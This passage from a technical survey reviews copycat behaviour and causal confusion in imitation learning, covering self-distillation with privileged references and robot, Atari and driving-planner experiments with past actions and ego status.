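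A teacher's success is therefore a poor guide to what the student will learn. *PAST* (Feng, Feng and Chen, 2026) derives the same decomposition for teachers that also see the student's finished response, and proves that a teacher that always succeeds can leave the student unchanged. Suppose the task is to write ten letters, all A or all B. A student that writes As and Bs at random succeeds once in 512 attempts on average. The teacher looks at the last letter of the student's response and recommends that letter at every position. Following this advice would always succeed, but the last letter is A half the time, so the recommendations average out to the student's existing behaviour. *PAST* also proves that if the teacher's changes raise the student's chance of success on average, given only what the student can see, that improvement remains after averaging.

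### Noise that averages to zero

The mutual information does not depend on the student's weights. It adds a constant to the loss and nothing to the average gradient, which points toward the averaged teacher just as the ideal loss would. Yang and colleagues therefore look at the gradient for a single reference and split it into two parts:

$$g(r) = -\sum_v \bar q(v)\, \nabla \log \pi(v) \;-\; \sum_v \left[q_r(v) - \bar q(v)\right] \nabla \log \pi(v)$$

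The first sum is the same for all references, while the second depends on $r$ and averages to zero over references. In the example with two methods, a student at the ideal point still gets a push of strength 0.4 toward algebra whenever the reference uses algebra, and an equal push toward geometry whenever the reference uses geometry.

From this, Yang and colleagues derive two phases of training. At first the student is far from the averaged teacher, the shared part dominates, and the student improves. As it gets closer, the shared part shrinks but the reference-specific part does not. They argue that the leftover pushes accumulate and drive the student to store links between particular problems and their references. Accuracy that rises early and then falls, as in their experiments, would fit this account. (Their formula for the size of the reference-specific part leaves out interactions between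 tokens, as their appendix acknowledges. It is better evidence that the noise exists than of how large it is.)

### Where the harm could come from

A loss that can't reach zero is common in machine learning and usually harmless. Nobody can predict the next word of a novel with certainty, so a language model trained on novels has a minimum loss above zero and noisy gradients near that minimum. Such models still learn well because the noise cancels over many examples. If the reference-specific pushes also cancelled, informed self-distillation would converge on the averaged teacher.

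These pushes might not cancel on a finite dataset. If each training problem comes with only one reference, the push has the same direction every time that problem repeats. A student with enough capacity can memorize which reference belongs to which problem and match the teacher on all of them. The supposedly permanent part of the loss then disappears on those problems, because the problem now identifies the reference. The memorization explanation is therefore coherent, but it depends more on repeated data than on the decomposition. If this explanation is right, giving each problem several different references, or using each problem only once, should reduce the damage.

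Memorized references don't explain the most visible leak, in which students mention a "reference solution" that isn't in their input. A teacher could favour that phrase whatever its reference contains. The averaged teacher would then favour it too, and the shared part of the gradient, which Yang and colleagues call beneficial, would teach it to the student. Robert and Qader review evidence that a teacher that sees the solution gives less probability to words such as "wait" and "maybe", which students need when they search for an answer. If that happens with every reference, the shared part of the gradient could also teach the student to stop using these words, even without any noise.

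Two later papers reach similar conclusions. *DemoPSD* (2026) accepts Yang and colleagues' argument but adds that the teacher may be a poor target even without leakage, because a student that copied the teacher exactly would lose its own ability to reason. *STEPS* (2026), which distils only selected tokens, notes that privileged information can still affect the update when the reference-specific variance is zero.

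Another objection is that the mutual information can be zero even when there is a gap between student and teacher. The problem "factor 2,021 into primes" has only one answer, 43 × 47. If the reference is just that answer, it adds no information to the problem, so the mutual information is zero. The student lacks only the computation. A student with more capacity or more time to reason could therefore close the gap, whereas Yang and colleagues say that no student can.

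They anticipate part of this objection, arguing that a problem usually has many valid lines of reasoning, so the reference is still uncertain once the problem is known. This holds for full solutions but not for bare answers. They also argue that a student that can't derive the reference from the problem should treat it as unknown. This is a reasonable way to describe a student with limited abilities, but it changes the theorem, because the uncertainty then depends on what the student can work out. It would shrink as the student improved, and the mutual information would no longer be a constant.

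The same difficulty arises in *ViCuR* (Tian, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which trains models on questions about images. Instead of the answer, the teacher gets descriptions of relevant visual evidence, such as the geometric relations in a diagram. If a description is a function of the image and the question, the mutual information is zero, and the paper treats this as a reason to prefer descriptions. But the answer to a geometry problem is also a function of the diagram and the question, so the mutual information is zero for both kinds of help. A more plausible difference is that reading a relation off a diagram takes less work than solving the problem. *ViCuR* recognizes that the student still has to learn to extract the evidence, and adds a component to the network for that purpose.

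### The reconstruction rule

Robert and Qader conclude from this literature that privileged information is safe if the student can reconstruct it from what it perceives when deployed, and harmful if the student has to presuppose or memorize it. They base this rule mainly on robotics. In *Learning by Cheating*, a driving agent that sees the exact layout of the scene teaches one that has only a camera, which works because the student can largely recover the layout from the image. In a robot-control method called RMA, the student learns to regenerate the teacher's extra information from its own history. Mammadov and colleagues apply the rule to the teacher by letting it act only on a representation that can also be computed from the student's observations. They had to stop the teacher's reward from shaping that representation, because otherwise private information leaked back into it.

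The rule depends heavily on what "can" means. A student can in principle find the prime factors of 2,021, but it may not find them in time if it has to commit to an answer after ten tokens. In the corridor and the tiger puzzle, the student can discover the hidden fact by exploring, but imitation still fails because the teacher never demonstrates how to explore. A safer version would require the student to be able to work out the information before making the decision that depends on it, using only behaviour that its training teaches.

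For language models, the evidence for the rule is mixed. Robert and Qader rank kinds of privileged information by how much of the solution they reveal, with the bare answer as the riskiest, but say the literature only partly supports this ranking. They also report that the same information can harm models trained to reason at length and help models tuned to follow instructions. A rule based only on the information can't explain this difference between students.

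Information can also be useful when the student can't reconstruct it. A doctor can't infer a patient's next three months of symptoms from today's, but SVM+ can still learn from those later symptoms which patients to treat as exceptions. The student needs to be able to reconstruct the extra information when it has to match decisions that the teacher based on it. *From Self-Distillation to Self-Practice* distinguishes this use of the informed teacher, as a target, from its use as a weight, where it only adjusts how strongly each token counts. Yang and colleagues propose the second use as their remedy. The student's tokens become more or less likely depending on whether its final answer is correct, and the reference affects only by how much.

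## Robot and game experiments with past actions in the input

A direct way to test for copying is to add the expert's previous action to the student's input and see whether the student performs worse. De Haan and colleagues did this with MountainCar, a simulated one-legged robot called Hopper, and the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. Their experts were programs trained on each task by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a reward. One group of students received the previous action as an extra number in MountainCar and Hopper, and as a digit in the corner of the screen in the Atari games. The control group received random noise in place of the number, and Atari screens without the digit. Both groups had the same networks and demonstrations.

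Both groups predicted held-out expert actions almost perfectly. With more demonstrations, the control students approached the expert's reward. The students that could see the previous action needed many more demonstrations to do as well, or never did. Ordinary overfitting can't explain this, since in Pong the students that played worse had lower held-out error. But de Haan and colleagues added the previous action to the screen themselves, so the experiment doesn't show how often students copy when the input hasn't been altered this way.

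### Trying out masks

Their remedy is to find out by trial which inputs the student should ignore. Suppose the input consists of $n$ numbers. A mask $G$ has a 1 for each number the student may use and a 0 for the others, so there are $2^n$ possible masks. The procedure has four steps.

1. Train one network to act under any mask. For each training example, draw a random mask, set the forbidden inputs to zero, and feed the network both the result and the mask, so that $\pi_G(X) = f([X \odot G,\, G])$. The mask lets the network tell a real zero from a missing value.
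2. Draw a mask, let the student play one episode with it, and record the total reward.
3. Fit a linear regression that predicts the reward from the mask. Each input gets a weight, which is positive if using that input tends to raise the reward.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, favouring masks that the regression rates highly. At the end, keep the inputs with positive weights.

For Pong, de Haan and colleagues compressed each screen into 30 numbers, which allows more than a billion masks. The regression has to estimate only about 30 weights, because it assumes that each input helps or hurts by the same amount whichever other inputs are in use.

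Questions to an expert can replace the trial runs. The procedure looks for situations where different masks lead to very different actions, asks the expert what to do there, and keeps the mask that agrees best with the answers. In the brake-light example, a good situation to ask about would be a pedestrian in front of a car whose brake light is off.

On MountainCar and Hopper, trial runs found the correct mask within tens of episodes. In Pong and UpNDown, the students matched control students that used the same compressed screens, and in Enduro they improved. To check what the chosen mask ignored in Pong, De Haan and colleagues replaced the ignored numbers with random values and redrew the screen. The digit in the corner changed, but the ball and paddles stayed where they were.

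The trial runs were essential. A network trained only with step 1 and then given all its inputs has in effect been trained with dropout, a standard technique that hides random inputs. This helped on MountainCar and Hopper, though much less than the full search did, and UpNDown was the only Atari game where it helped.

The method didn't work on the Atari games with expert queries, possibly because agreeing with the expert is a poor proxy for scoring points. Its search also needs inputs that each describe one thing. When de Haan and colleagues mixed MountainCar's three inputs together with a fixed rotation, the final reward fell from −137 to −145 with trial runs and from −140 to −165 with expert queries. Wen and colleagues later tested the method on four simulated robots, and its average reward was somewhat lower than plain cloning's on all of them.

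### Measuring copying in simulated robots

Wen and colleagues tested for copying without deliberately adding a trace of the expert's decision to the input. They used six standard tasks from the physics simulator MuJoCo, most of which involve making a robot run or hop. The expert had full information, but the student saw only the joint positions at the current and previous steps. It needed both to work out how fast the joints were moving, but together they also reveal much of the expert's previous action.

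To measure copying, they trained a small network to predict an action from the nine actions before it, without any observations. They did this once for the expert's runs and once for the student's own runs. The action predictability ratio compares the two errors:

$$\text{ratio} = \frac{\text{error in predicting the expert's actions}}{\text{error in predicting the student's actions}}$$

A ratio above 1 means that the student's actions are more predictable from its own past than the expert's are, which suggests copying. Wen and colleagues report the logarithm of this ratio, so their threshold is 0. The students were more predictable than the experts in all six tasks. The errors and rewards for four of these tasks are as follows.

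| Task | Expert's error | Student's error | Ratio | Student's reward, as a share of the expert's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 0.693 | 0.018 | 39 | 11% |
| Hopper | 0.0086 | 0.0011 | 8.0 | 16% |
| Walker2D | 0.0247 | 0.0046 | 5.4 | 24% |
| HalfCheetah | 0.0981 | 0.0297 | 3.3 | 61% |

The higher the ratio, the lower the reward. This fits the idea that copying lowers the reward, but poor performance could also raise the ratio. Some HalfCheetah students never started to move, and a robot that lies still has very predictable actions, whatever caused it to fail. The tasks also differ in difficulty, with Humanoid much harder than HalfCheetah. A better test is to make copying difficult and see whether the reward goes up.

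Removing the earlier observation is the crudest way to prevent copying, and it usually makes students perform worse. In five of the six tasks, students with two observations did better than students with one, despite the copying. In HalfCheetah, the reward was 820 with two observations and −38 with one.

### Hiding only what a copier needs

Wen and colleagues therefore tried to keep the history but hide the previous action. One network, the encoder, turns the observations into features, and a second network chooses the action from those features. A third network, the adversary, is trained to predict the previous action from the same features. Training adjusts the encoder to make the second network's action more accurate and the adversary's prediction less accurate.

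In this simple form, the method removes too much. Consecutive actions are nearly always alike, so features that say nothing about the previous action say little about the current one either. The solution was to give the adversary the current action as well. The encoder then gains nothing by hiding what the two actions have in common. Leaving out a term that limits how much information the features carry, the training objective is

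$$\min_{E,F}\,\max_{D}\;\; \mathcal{L}\big(F(e_t),\, a_t\big) - \alpha\, \mathcal{L}\big(D(e_t, a_t),\, a_{t-1}\big)$$

where $E$ is the encoder that produces the features $e_t$, $F$ chooses the action, $D$ is the adversary, $\mathcal{L}$ measures prediction error and $\alpha$ sets how much the adversary counts.

In the recording of 100 frames at a traffic light, the current action is "drive" in 40 frames. If the adversary guesses that the previous action in these frames was also "drive", it is right 39 times without looking at the features. The features could help it only at frame 61, by showing that the car had just been braking. The encoder has to hide this information, which is the same information a copying student would act on, but the features can still show that the light is green.

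With this method, the reward rose from 293 to 1,086 in Hopper and from 592 to 1,296 in Walker2D, still below the experts' 1,780 and 2,428. In HalfCheetah it reached 1,250, close to the expert's 1,336. When the adversary didn't receive the current action, Hopper students earned only 322, but Walker2D students did just as well as with it.

In Hopper, choosing the policy with the lower error on held-out expert actions would again have been wrong. The adversary without the information limit raised that error from 0.00089 to 0.00948, but it also raised the reward from 293 to 683.

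Humanoid had by far the highest ratio, and the method cut it from 39 to about 5. But the reward only rose from 565 to 671, while the expert earned 4,963. Either copying wasn't the main thing holding this student back, or the method replaced one weakness with another. DAgger did much better in some tasks when it could query the expert often enough, earning 2,170 in Walker2D with 1,000 queries.

The adversary didn't work well on camera images. *Resolving Copycat Problems in Visual Imitation Learning via Residual Action Prediction* (Chuang, Yang and colleagues, 2022) tested it on rendered images of the same kinds of robot, and in HalfCheetah it earned a reward of 270, compared with 615 for plain cloning. The paper's own method trains a memory network to predict the change in action, $a_t - a_{t-1}$, instead of the action itself. The target is zero whether the expert brakes twice in a row or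 drives twice in a row, so storing the previous action does little to help the memory network predict the target. A separate network combines the memory network's features with the current image to choose the action. This raised the reward to 914 in HalfCheetah, and from 614 to 800 in Walker2D.

### Diffusion policies and the opposite problem

The students described so far were regression policies, which output one action for each input, or simple classifiers. Many newer robots use diffusion policies, which start from random numbers and refine them step by step into a sequence of movements. If experts passed an obstacle sometimes on the left and sometimes on the right, a diffusion policy can choose one side instead of averaging the two.

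In *Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction*, Torne, Tang and colleagues (2025) measured the action predictability ratio of regression and diffusion policies on three simulated robot-arm tasks. Regression policies had ratios above 1, as in the earlier work. Diffusion policies had ratios far below 1, in some cases by a factor of 10 to 100. Torne and colleagues conclude that diffusion policies use past actions too little, even with a long history in their input.

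Torne and colleagues' remedy, past-token prediction, is almost the reverse of the adversary. The policy has to output the actions of the past 16 steps along with the next ones, so it must retain the information about past actions in its history. They also trained the image encoder on short histories first and then froze it, mainly to save time and memory. The table gives success rates in percent for the three tasks and for a longer version of Square that requires memory.

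| Task | Diffusion: no history | Diffusion: history | Diffusion: history and past-token prediction | Regression: no history | Regression: history | Regression: history and past-token prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 79 | 17 | 89 | 19 | 78 | 74 |
| Tool Hang | 51 | 0 | 75 | 14 | 40 | 41 |
| Transport | 60 | 0 | 67 | 48 | 51 | 63 |
| Long Square | 12 | 3 | 93 | 0 | 89 | 90 |

Adding history to diffusion policies badly hurt performance unless they also used past-token prediction, in which case it helped a lot. The same pattern appeared on real robots, where policies with past-token prediction succeeded 70% of the time on average across four tasks that required memory, compared with 15% for policies without history. Policies with history but no past-token prediction almost never succeeded on three of the four tasks.

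The regression policies had ratios above 1, which are supposed to indicate copying, yet history improved them on every task in the table. On Push-T, which is not in the table, history reduced their success rate from 64% to 31%. A ratio above 1 is therefore not enough to conclude that a student will fail.

A low ratio is also hard to interpret, because a policy can move erratically for many reasons, which makes its actions unpredictable. Torne and colleagues observed that the diffusion policies with plain history often failed at basic movements such as grasping. Missing information probably didn't cause these failures, because the policies still did poorly when given the previous 16 actions directly. Long histories evidently cause more than one kind of problem, since Wen and colleagues had improved their students by removing information about past actions, while Torne and colleagues improved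 theirs by forcing them to keep it.

### Re-testing long histories

Agarwal and colleagues suspected that the data and the network had caused the problems that earlier work blamed on long histories. They trained nearly 200 diffusion policies, varying the task, the number of demonstrations, the length of the history and the network design. One design, a transformer of the type Torne and colleagues had used, largely failed with long histories. Enlarging it and removing a restriction on how it processes actions didn't fix this. A convolutional network that could look up each past frame separately did much better.

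One of their tasks measures memory separately from skill. A block starts on the left or the right, and the robot has to push it to the centre, move away, and then push it back to the side it came from. Returning the block to either side demonstrates pushing skill, and the share of those returns that end on the correct side measures memory. With 24 demonstrations, policies with long histories often failed to push the block properly, but when they succeeded, they usually chose the correct side. With 48, they performed well on both measures.

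A similar task that used grasping needed only 12 demonstrations. Pushing needs more precision, because a push one centimetre off centre turns the block, while a grip that far off still holds the brick. So a long history seems to make precise movements harder to learn from few examples, which would be unexpected if copying were the main problem.

With 50 demonstrations of Square and one of the weaker network designs, longer histories lowered both the error on held-out demonstrations and the success rate. The digit on the screen had the same effect in Pong. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, which leads the robot into unfamiliar situations. They suggest training one policy on a mixture of short and long histories. On several tasks with few demonstrations, long-history policies trained this way performed as well as the best short-history ones.

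The re-test gave less support for past-token prediction. All of the main policies predicted past actions, because the original diffusion-policy method does so, and some of them still failed. Agarwal and colleagues found no consistent difference when they switched it off. Freezing the image encoder, which Torne and colleagues had presented as a way to save computation, contributed to the success on most tasks. The 2025 method also draws several candidate movements and picks the one that best matches the robot's past. In the re-test this made no real difference, with 176 successes rather than 175 in 200 attempts at Square, and 190 rather than 188 at Push-T.

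These results are broad but somewhat noisy. Each setting had a single training run, and the reported success rate is from the best of several saved versions, which inflates the results for all the policies. Agarwal and colleagues also leave open how much causal confusion affects diffusion policies, since they didn't test for it directly.

Mark and colleagues found that freezing the encoder lowered the score on the password task from 55.5% to 43.5%. Their policy didn't predict past actions, though, and Agarwal and colleagues think that freezing the encoder and predicting past actions may work better together. That could explain the disagreement, as could the different tasks and networks.

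### Keeping only the key frames

Demonstrations cover few of the possible histories, as one of Mark and colleagues' tasks shows. A robot has to put two handfuls of marshmallows into a bowl and then press a button. It may miss once or three times, or drop something on the way, and each variation produces a history unlike any in the demonstrations. Only the number of handfuls in the bowl matters for deciding what to do next.

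BPP (Big Picture Policies) replaces the full history with a few key frames. About once a second, a separate vision-language model answers a yes-or-no question about the camera image, such as whether the robot has just dropped marshmallows into the bowl. When the answer changes from no to yes, BPP stores the frame. The policy sees the stored frames and the current one. The vision-language model takes three to five seconds to answer, so during training BPP withholds key frames from the last three seconds to prepare the policy for this delay.

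On four real tasks, BPP scored 53.6% on average, compared with 31.8% for past-token prediction, 14.4% for policies that saw only the current frame, and 12.8% for policies with plain history. The number of trials was small. In a task where the robot had to search six drawers for a key, BPP succeeded in 6 of 18 attempts, the current-frame policy in 2, and the other two in none.

The failures with plain history look a lot like copying. On the marshmallow task, the robot sometimes made the dropping movement with an empty gripper, or went back for another grasp when it already had a handful. It was replaying the expert's whole sequence from the demonstrations, rather than just repeating the last action, regardless of what the camera showed.

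Past-token prediction helped on two of the four tasks. Mark and colleagues attribute the difference to whether past movements reveal the state of the task. When a robot pulls back from a drawer, it may have found the drawer empty or failed to grasp the key. The movement is the same in both cases, so reproducing it doesn't help the robot decide where to look next.

They also found a reason why some policies with plain history had avoided collapse. These policies predicted 50 actions at a time. When Mark and colleagues reduced this to 10, performance fell sharply with history but hardly changed for a policy that had the true state of the task in its input. Predicting 50 actions and carrying out only the first 10 still worked much better than predicting 10, so the benefit must come from training. Training on 50 actions probably helps because the previous action is a good guess for the next step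 but a poor one for a movement 50 steps long.

More data also helped eventually. In a mug-swapping task, additional demonstrations at first made the plain-history policy worse, but with enough of them it caught up with BPP. This agrees with the results of Agarwal and colleagues, who needed even fewer demonstrations. On their own version of the marshmallow task, policies with a plain history of 92 frames reached high success rates after 100 demonstrations, whereas Mark and colleagues had used 250 and reached a success rate of 25%. The two results aren't directly comparable because the robots differed.

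### How common copying is in current policies

According to *ActMem-VLA* (2026), many current vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements, have no history in their input. They therefore can't copy from it, but they can get stuck when two stages of a task look the same. *Workspace Models* (2026) still lists causal confusion and copycat behaviour among the risks of adding history, and argues that robotics rarely has enough data to train policies that take all past frames as input.

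Other recent models use past information with fairly good results. *Acting While Understanding* (2026) feeds about one second of executed actions into the part of the model that generates movements. This seems to invite copying, and the method adds a little noise to those actions during training. *How Should Vision-Language-Action Models Use Proprioceptive State?* (2026) found that eight frames of the robot's own state improved performance, while long raw histories could be harmful. *SimpleMemVLA* (2026) describes tests in which the history contained a demonstration that began with "move forward". When the researchers swapped it for one that began with "move right", the robot moved right. A policy that only continued its own last movement wouldn't have responded to the swap.

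Copying is only one possible reason when a long history lowers performance. *MOON* (2026) examines agents that follow written directions through a scene. Some time after an agent had left the route, a full-length history lowered its success by 13.2 percentage points. The loss was similar with a shuffled history (13.0 points) and with one from another scene (12.5 points). Copying from the history should have made the result depend on which history the agent received. Random noise of the same length lowered success by 7.7 points. Much of the harm therefore came from the length of the input, not from what it revealed about past actions.

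Copying is still a serious problem when the input explicitly includes the last command and commands change slowly. In *Aero-VPA*, Lee (2026) trained a drone to fly through simulated forests using about 5.5 million frames and flow matching, a method closely related to diffusion. The policy's typical error on held-out expert flights was 0.02 metres per second, but it failed all 60 missions when it flew the drone itself.

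Lee then swapped parts of the input between frames and found that the drone's command barely depended on the camera image of the forest or the goal. Swapping either one changed the command by 0.01 metres per second. Swapping the previous command changed it by 0.85 metres per second and brought it close to what the expert had done in the frame that the swapped command came from.

Removing the last command from the input didn't solve the problem, because the policy began to copy the drone's measured velocity, which follows the command after a short delay. Training with DAgger raised the success rate to 21.1%, but further rounds brought no improvement, and the policies still copied the last command on the expert's frames. More recordings of the same kind would probably not have helped. On the expert's flights, the last command was within about 0.02 metres per second of the next one, so the recordings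 contained very little evidence against copying it.

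## Driving data and driving tests

In the Atari experiments, researchers drew the previous action on the screen, but driving recordings already contain similar traces. A car's speed, acceleration and recent path all result from what the driver did a moment ago. Engineers also have good reason to give a student this information, since a driver who doesn't know the car's speed can't decide when to brake. Driving is therefore a more realistic setting for studying copying than a modified video game, but the results are harder to interpret.

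### A trail of past positions

Wang, Devin and colleagues (2019), in *Monocular Plan View Networks for Autonomous Driving*, trained students to imitate the built-in driver of the video game Grand Theft Auto V. The students saw the view through the windshield and an overhead picture of nearby vehicles and pedestrians, which the system computed from the same camera image. The overhead picture also showed a trail of the car's past positions in some versions and a coarse road map in others. It either turned with the car or always had north at the top.

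| Overhead picture | Offline loss | Distance between interventions | Collisions per 100 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turns with car | 0.989 | 268.95 | 3.38 |
| Turns with car, trail | 0.834 | 144.92 | 6.49 |
| Turns with car, road map | 1.010 | 218.94 | 4.12 |
| North up | 0.969 | 235.85 | 2.46 |
| North up, trail | 0.853 | 96.70 | 6.60 |
| North up, road map | 0.975 | 213.79 | 3.46 |

The offline loss, which Wang and colleagues call perplexity, is the average negative logarithm of the probability the student gave to the expert's action. If the logarithms are natural, adding the trail raised the typical probability from 37% to 43% in the view that turns with the car. But in eight places not seen in training, the student with the trail drove about half as far between interventions as the student without it, and collided almost twice as often.

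De Haan and colleagues reproduce this comparison as strong evidence that causal confusion occurs in realistic driving. Wang and colleagues had attributed the result to behavioural cloning's tendency to overfit to the expert's data. The road map is a useful control. Adding it also shortened the distance, so some of the harm might come from any extra input. But the trail did far more harm than the map, and only the trail improved the offline score, which is the pattern that copying would produce. The evidence still has gaps, because collision counts varied a lot (6.49 ± 5.72 with the trail) and neither group altered the trail to see whether the student's actions followed it.

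A few months earlier, *ChauffeurNet* (Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale, 2018) had described how such a trail could mislead a student. Its network, developed at the self-driving company Waymo, plans a path from an overhead drawing that shows the car's positions over the last eight seconds as a row of dots. The dots bunch up before a stop sign because human drivers slow down there. If the network learned to stop only when the dots get closer together, it would fail on the road in the same way as the student that relied on the brake light. To prevent this, Bansal and colleagues hid all but the current position in a random half of the training examples.

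De Haan and colleagues list ChauffeurNet among earlier work in which history made imitation worse, but the original paper doesn't compare imitation with and without history. Bansal and colleagues hid the trail in all five versions of the network they tested, so their results don't show how much hiding it helped. They do show that the final network responded to stop signs, since it behaved correctly in 20 simulated scenes both with the signs drawn in and without them.

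The final network was also trained with artificial disturbances and collision penalties. The simplest version, plain cloning with the trail hidden half the time, had a lower error on held-out recordings than the final network, but it hit a parked car in about half of the trials, compared with 10%. Both versions were trained with the trail hidden equally often, so copying is unlikely to explain the difference. A network can also score well offline and drive badly for other reasons.

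### Cars that stay stopped

A student can get stuck even if it sees no trail. In *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019) trained students in the CARLA simulator that received a single camera image, the car's current speed and a navigation command such as "turn left". Some of these cars stopped and never started again, which Codevilla and colleagues call the inertia problem. The cause is the same as for the copying car at the traffic light, except that the trace is the car's low speed.

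They counted the test drives that failed because the car had stood still, without using the throttle, for at least the last eight seconds. The share of such failures increased with the amount of training data, which ranged from 2 to 100 hours. The best overall results in most conditions came from only 10 hours. This looks like a problem for the view that enough recordings will cure a clone, but all of the recordings came from one town. More hours added many more frames of ordinary driving and not much variety. (Bansal and colleagues had removed long stationary periods from their recordings, which may have spared them some of this trouble.)

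Without the speed input, the student couldn't tell from a single image whether to speed up or slow down. Codevilla and colleagues therefore kept the input and trained the image network to estimate the car's speed as well, so that it would learn visual cues such as traffic lights and free space ahead. In a new town with new weather, this raised the success rate from 66% to 90% on empty streets and from 13% to 24% in dense traffic. In regular traffic the rate barely changed, from 54% to 56%, and some cars still got stuck.

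The recordings don't fully determine whether a student will have this problem. Codevilla and colleagues trained two students on the same data, changing only the random seed. One often stopped for no reason and ran out of time, while the other was more likely to run into the car in front.

### Planning without cameras

The most widely discussed case concerns nuScenes, a set of about 1,000 short recordings of real driving in Boston and Singapore. Researchers use it to test planners, the systems that decide where a car should go next. The planner predicts the car's path over the next three seconds. The main score is computed offline, as the average distance between this prediction and the path the human driver took.

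Zhai, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes*, built a planner from a small three-layer network, with no camera or lidar (a laser scanner). Its input was 21 numbers for the car's last four positions and headings, its velocity, its acceleration and a command to go left, right or straight. With only the past positions and headings, its average error was 0.97 metres. Adding acceleration reduced this to 0.49, then adding velocity to 0.35, and adding the command to 0.29. Two leading planners that used cameras, VAD and UniAD, had errors of 0.37 and 1.03 metres.

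The command was a leak, because Zhai and colleagues computed it from the path that the planner was supposed to predict. Following common practice, they set it to "left" or "right" if the car moved more than two metres sideways in the next three seconds. But even before it received the command, the planner without cameras outperformed VAD. VAD still had a slightly lower rate of predicted collisions, 0.14% against 0.19%, a difference of two or three cases out of 4,819. Zhai and colleagues called their own planner "an impractical toy" that could not drive a real car.

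Li, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, looked for the reasons behind this result. "Ego status" means data about the car's own motion, such as its speed, acceleration and turning rate. The team first removed the car's past positions from the planner's input, because a human driver had produced them, and the error was still only 0.35 metres. So the planner didn't need the driver's earlier path to do well.

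One reason was that the car drives straight in 73.9% of the data, so continuing straight at the current speed gave an error of 0.83 metres. The other reason was that the scoring barely penalized a planned path that ran off the road. Li and colleagues therefore measured how often paths crossed the edge of the road. The figure was 8.62% for going straight, 2.93% for their planner without cameras, 2.47% for VAD and 1.59% for UniAD. This measure separates the planners better, but a planner that predicts almost no movement gets an excellent score.

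UniAD and VAD were also getting some of the ego status by a route that their developers had overlooked. Both used a component that mixed the car's own motion into its picture of the scene. Removing this motion data barely affected how well the component detected objects, but it raised UniAD's planning error from 0.66 to 1.03 metres and VAD's from 0.72 to 1.25 metres. A planner that seems to rely on its cameras can therefore be getting the car's speed through the vision system.

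### Giving a planner the wrong speed

To find out what VAD relied on, Li and colleagues altered its inputs after training. When they replaced all camera images with blank ones, its object detection failed completely, but its planning error rose only from 0.37 to 0.46 metres. When they kept the images and set the speed to zero, the error rose to 6.16 metres. In a version of VAD trained without ego status, blanking the cameras raised the error from 1.25 to 4.33 metres. This suggests that the images contained information useful for planning, but that VAD made little use of it when it also had the speed.

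Tang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status*, repeated the speed test with their own copy of VAD. Setting the speed to zero raised its error from 0.61 to 5.54 metres, an increase of more than 800%. Their new planner combines a plan made from the scene with one made with access to ego status. In the same test, its error rose from 0.47 to 4.08 metres. This is a smaller increase in metres but still about 770%, although they present the planner as much less dependent on speed. Tang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *CausalVAD*, used a different method to remove misleading correlations and got a similar result. Their planner's error rose from 0.54 to 4.80 metres, and that of a small version of VAD rose from 0.74 to 6.94 metres.

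Even a planner that copies nothing should do badly on this test. Suppose a car is travelling at a steady 10 metres per second. After one, two and three seconds it will be 10, 20 and 30 metres ahead. A sensible planner that believes the car is standing still might pull away at 2 metres per second squared, so it expects to be 1, 4 and 9 metres ahead. Its average error is

$$\frac{9 + 16 + 21}{3} \approx 15.3 \text{ metres}$$

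A planner could in principle detect from the images that the speed was wrong, but if the speeds in the training data were always right, training did not reward it for doing so. The speed test shows that the planner uses its speed input, as a good driver would. The result with blank cameras is more worrying, because no good driver could plan almost as well without seeing the road. But that result partly reflects how rarely the nuScenes recordings require a driver to react to anything.

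*Perceives but Doesn't Brake* (2026) studies a driving model that writes out its reasoning, and analyzes speed and steering separately. In 120 recordings of moderate-speed driving on curved roads, removing the history of the car's motion changed the planned speed roughly ten times as much as blanking the cameras did. The cameras were much more important for steering. In another 120 recordings of unusual events such as roadworks and dense crowds, the ratio for speed was about twelve. This is stronger evidence of a problem than the nuScenes results, because in these situations a driver should slow down in response to something visible.

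Written reasoning doesn't guarantee that a model is using what it sees, either. Oh and Lee (2026), in *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason*, trained vision-language models to explain how an accident could have been avoided and then choose to stop, slow down or keep going. Most of the models became more cautious. But hiding the objects that had caused the accident changed their decisions about as often as hiding irrelevant ones. Without that comparison, the changed decisions might have looked like evidence of understanding.

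### When the planner drives

These tests still scored planners against recordings. Tang, Feng and colleagues also ran VAD on Bench2Drive, a benchmark in the CARLA simulator where the planner's own actions determine what happens next, so the score measures how VAD performs when it controls the car.

| Speed given to VAD | Error on nuScenes recordings | Driving score on Bench2Drive |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.61 m | 44.35 |
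| Zero | 5.54 m | 14.63 |
| Half | 3.05 m | 41.22 |
| One and a half times | 3.22 m | 22.78 |

Halving VAD's speed input and raising it by half caused nearly the same error on the recordings. In the simulator, halving it hardly mattered, but raising it cut the score by about half, so the size of the offline error was a poor guide to the damage. Perhaps a planner that underestimates its speed mostly drives too slowly, whereas one that overestimates it plans movements that the car can't follow safely. These results show only that a wrong speed makes VAD drive badly, not that it would drive better if it relied less on the correct one.

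Planners that do well on recordings often drive much worse in simulation, and some researchers attribute this to causal confusion. *Prioritizing Perception-Guided Self-Supervision* (2025) does too, but traces the confusion to noise in the human drivers' recorded paths. Its planner, which trains on signals from its own perception of the scene, reached a driving score of 78.08 on Bench2Drive. That is far above VAD's score, but the difference doesn't measure how much VAD was copying.

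A low driving score can have more ordinary causes. *Closed-Loop Refinement and Execution for Learned Driving Planners* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) left VAD and its inputs unchanged and added a control system that adjusts its planned paths to make progress and avoid other road users. This raised the driving score from 42.26 to 55.89 and reduced collisions from 117 to 97 over 220 routes. CausalVAD, which was designed to remove misleading correlations, raised its baseline's score from 42.73 to 49.83. The two studies used different copies of VAD, so the comparison is rough. But VAD's driving could evidently be improved a good deal without changing what it had learned.

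A more direct test is to train planners with and without ego status and let both drive with accurate readings. *DriveMLP* (2026) makes this comparison on nuPlan, another driving benchmark, in simulations where the planner controls the car. A cloned transformer scored 61.25 without ego status and 54.76 with it. For a simpler cloned network, the scores were 54.90 and 53.64. When the simpler network was trained by reinforcement learning in simulation instead, ego status raised its score from 78.79 to 90.38.

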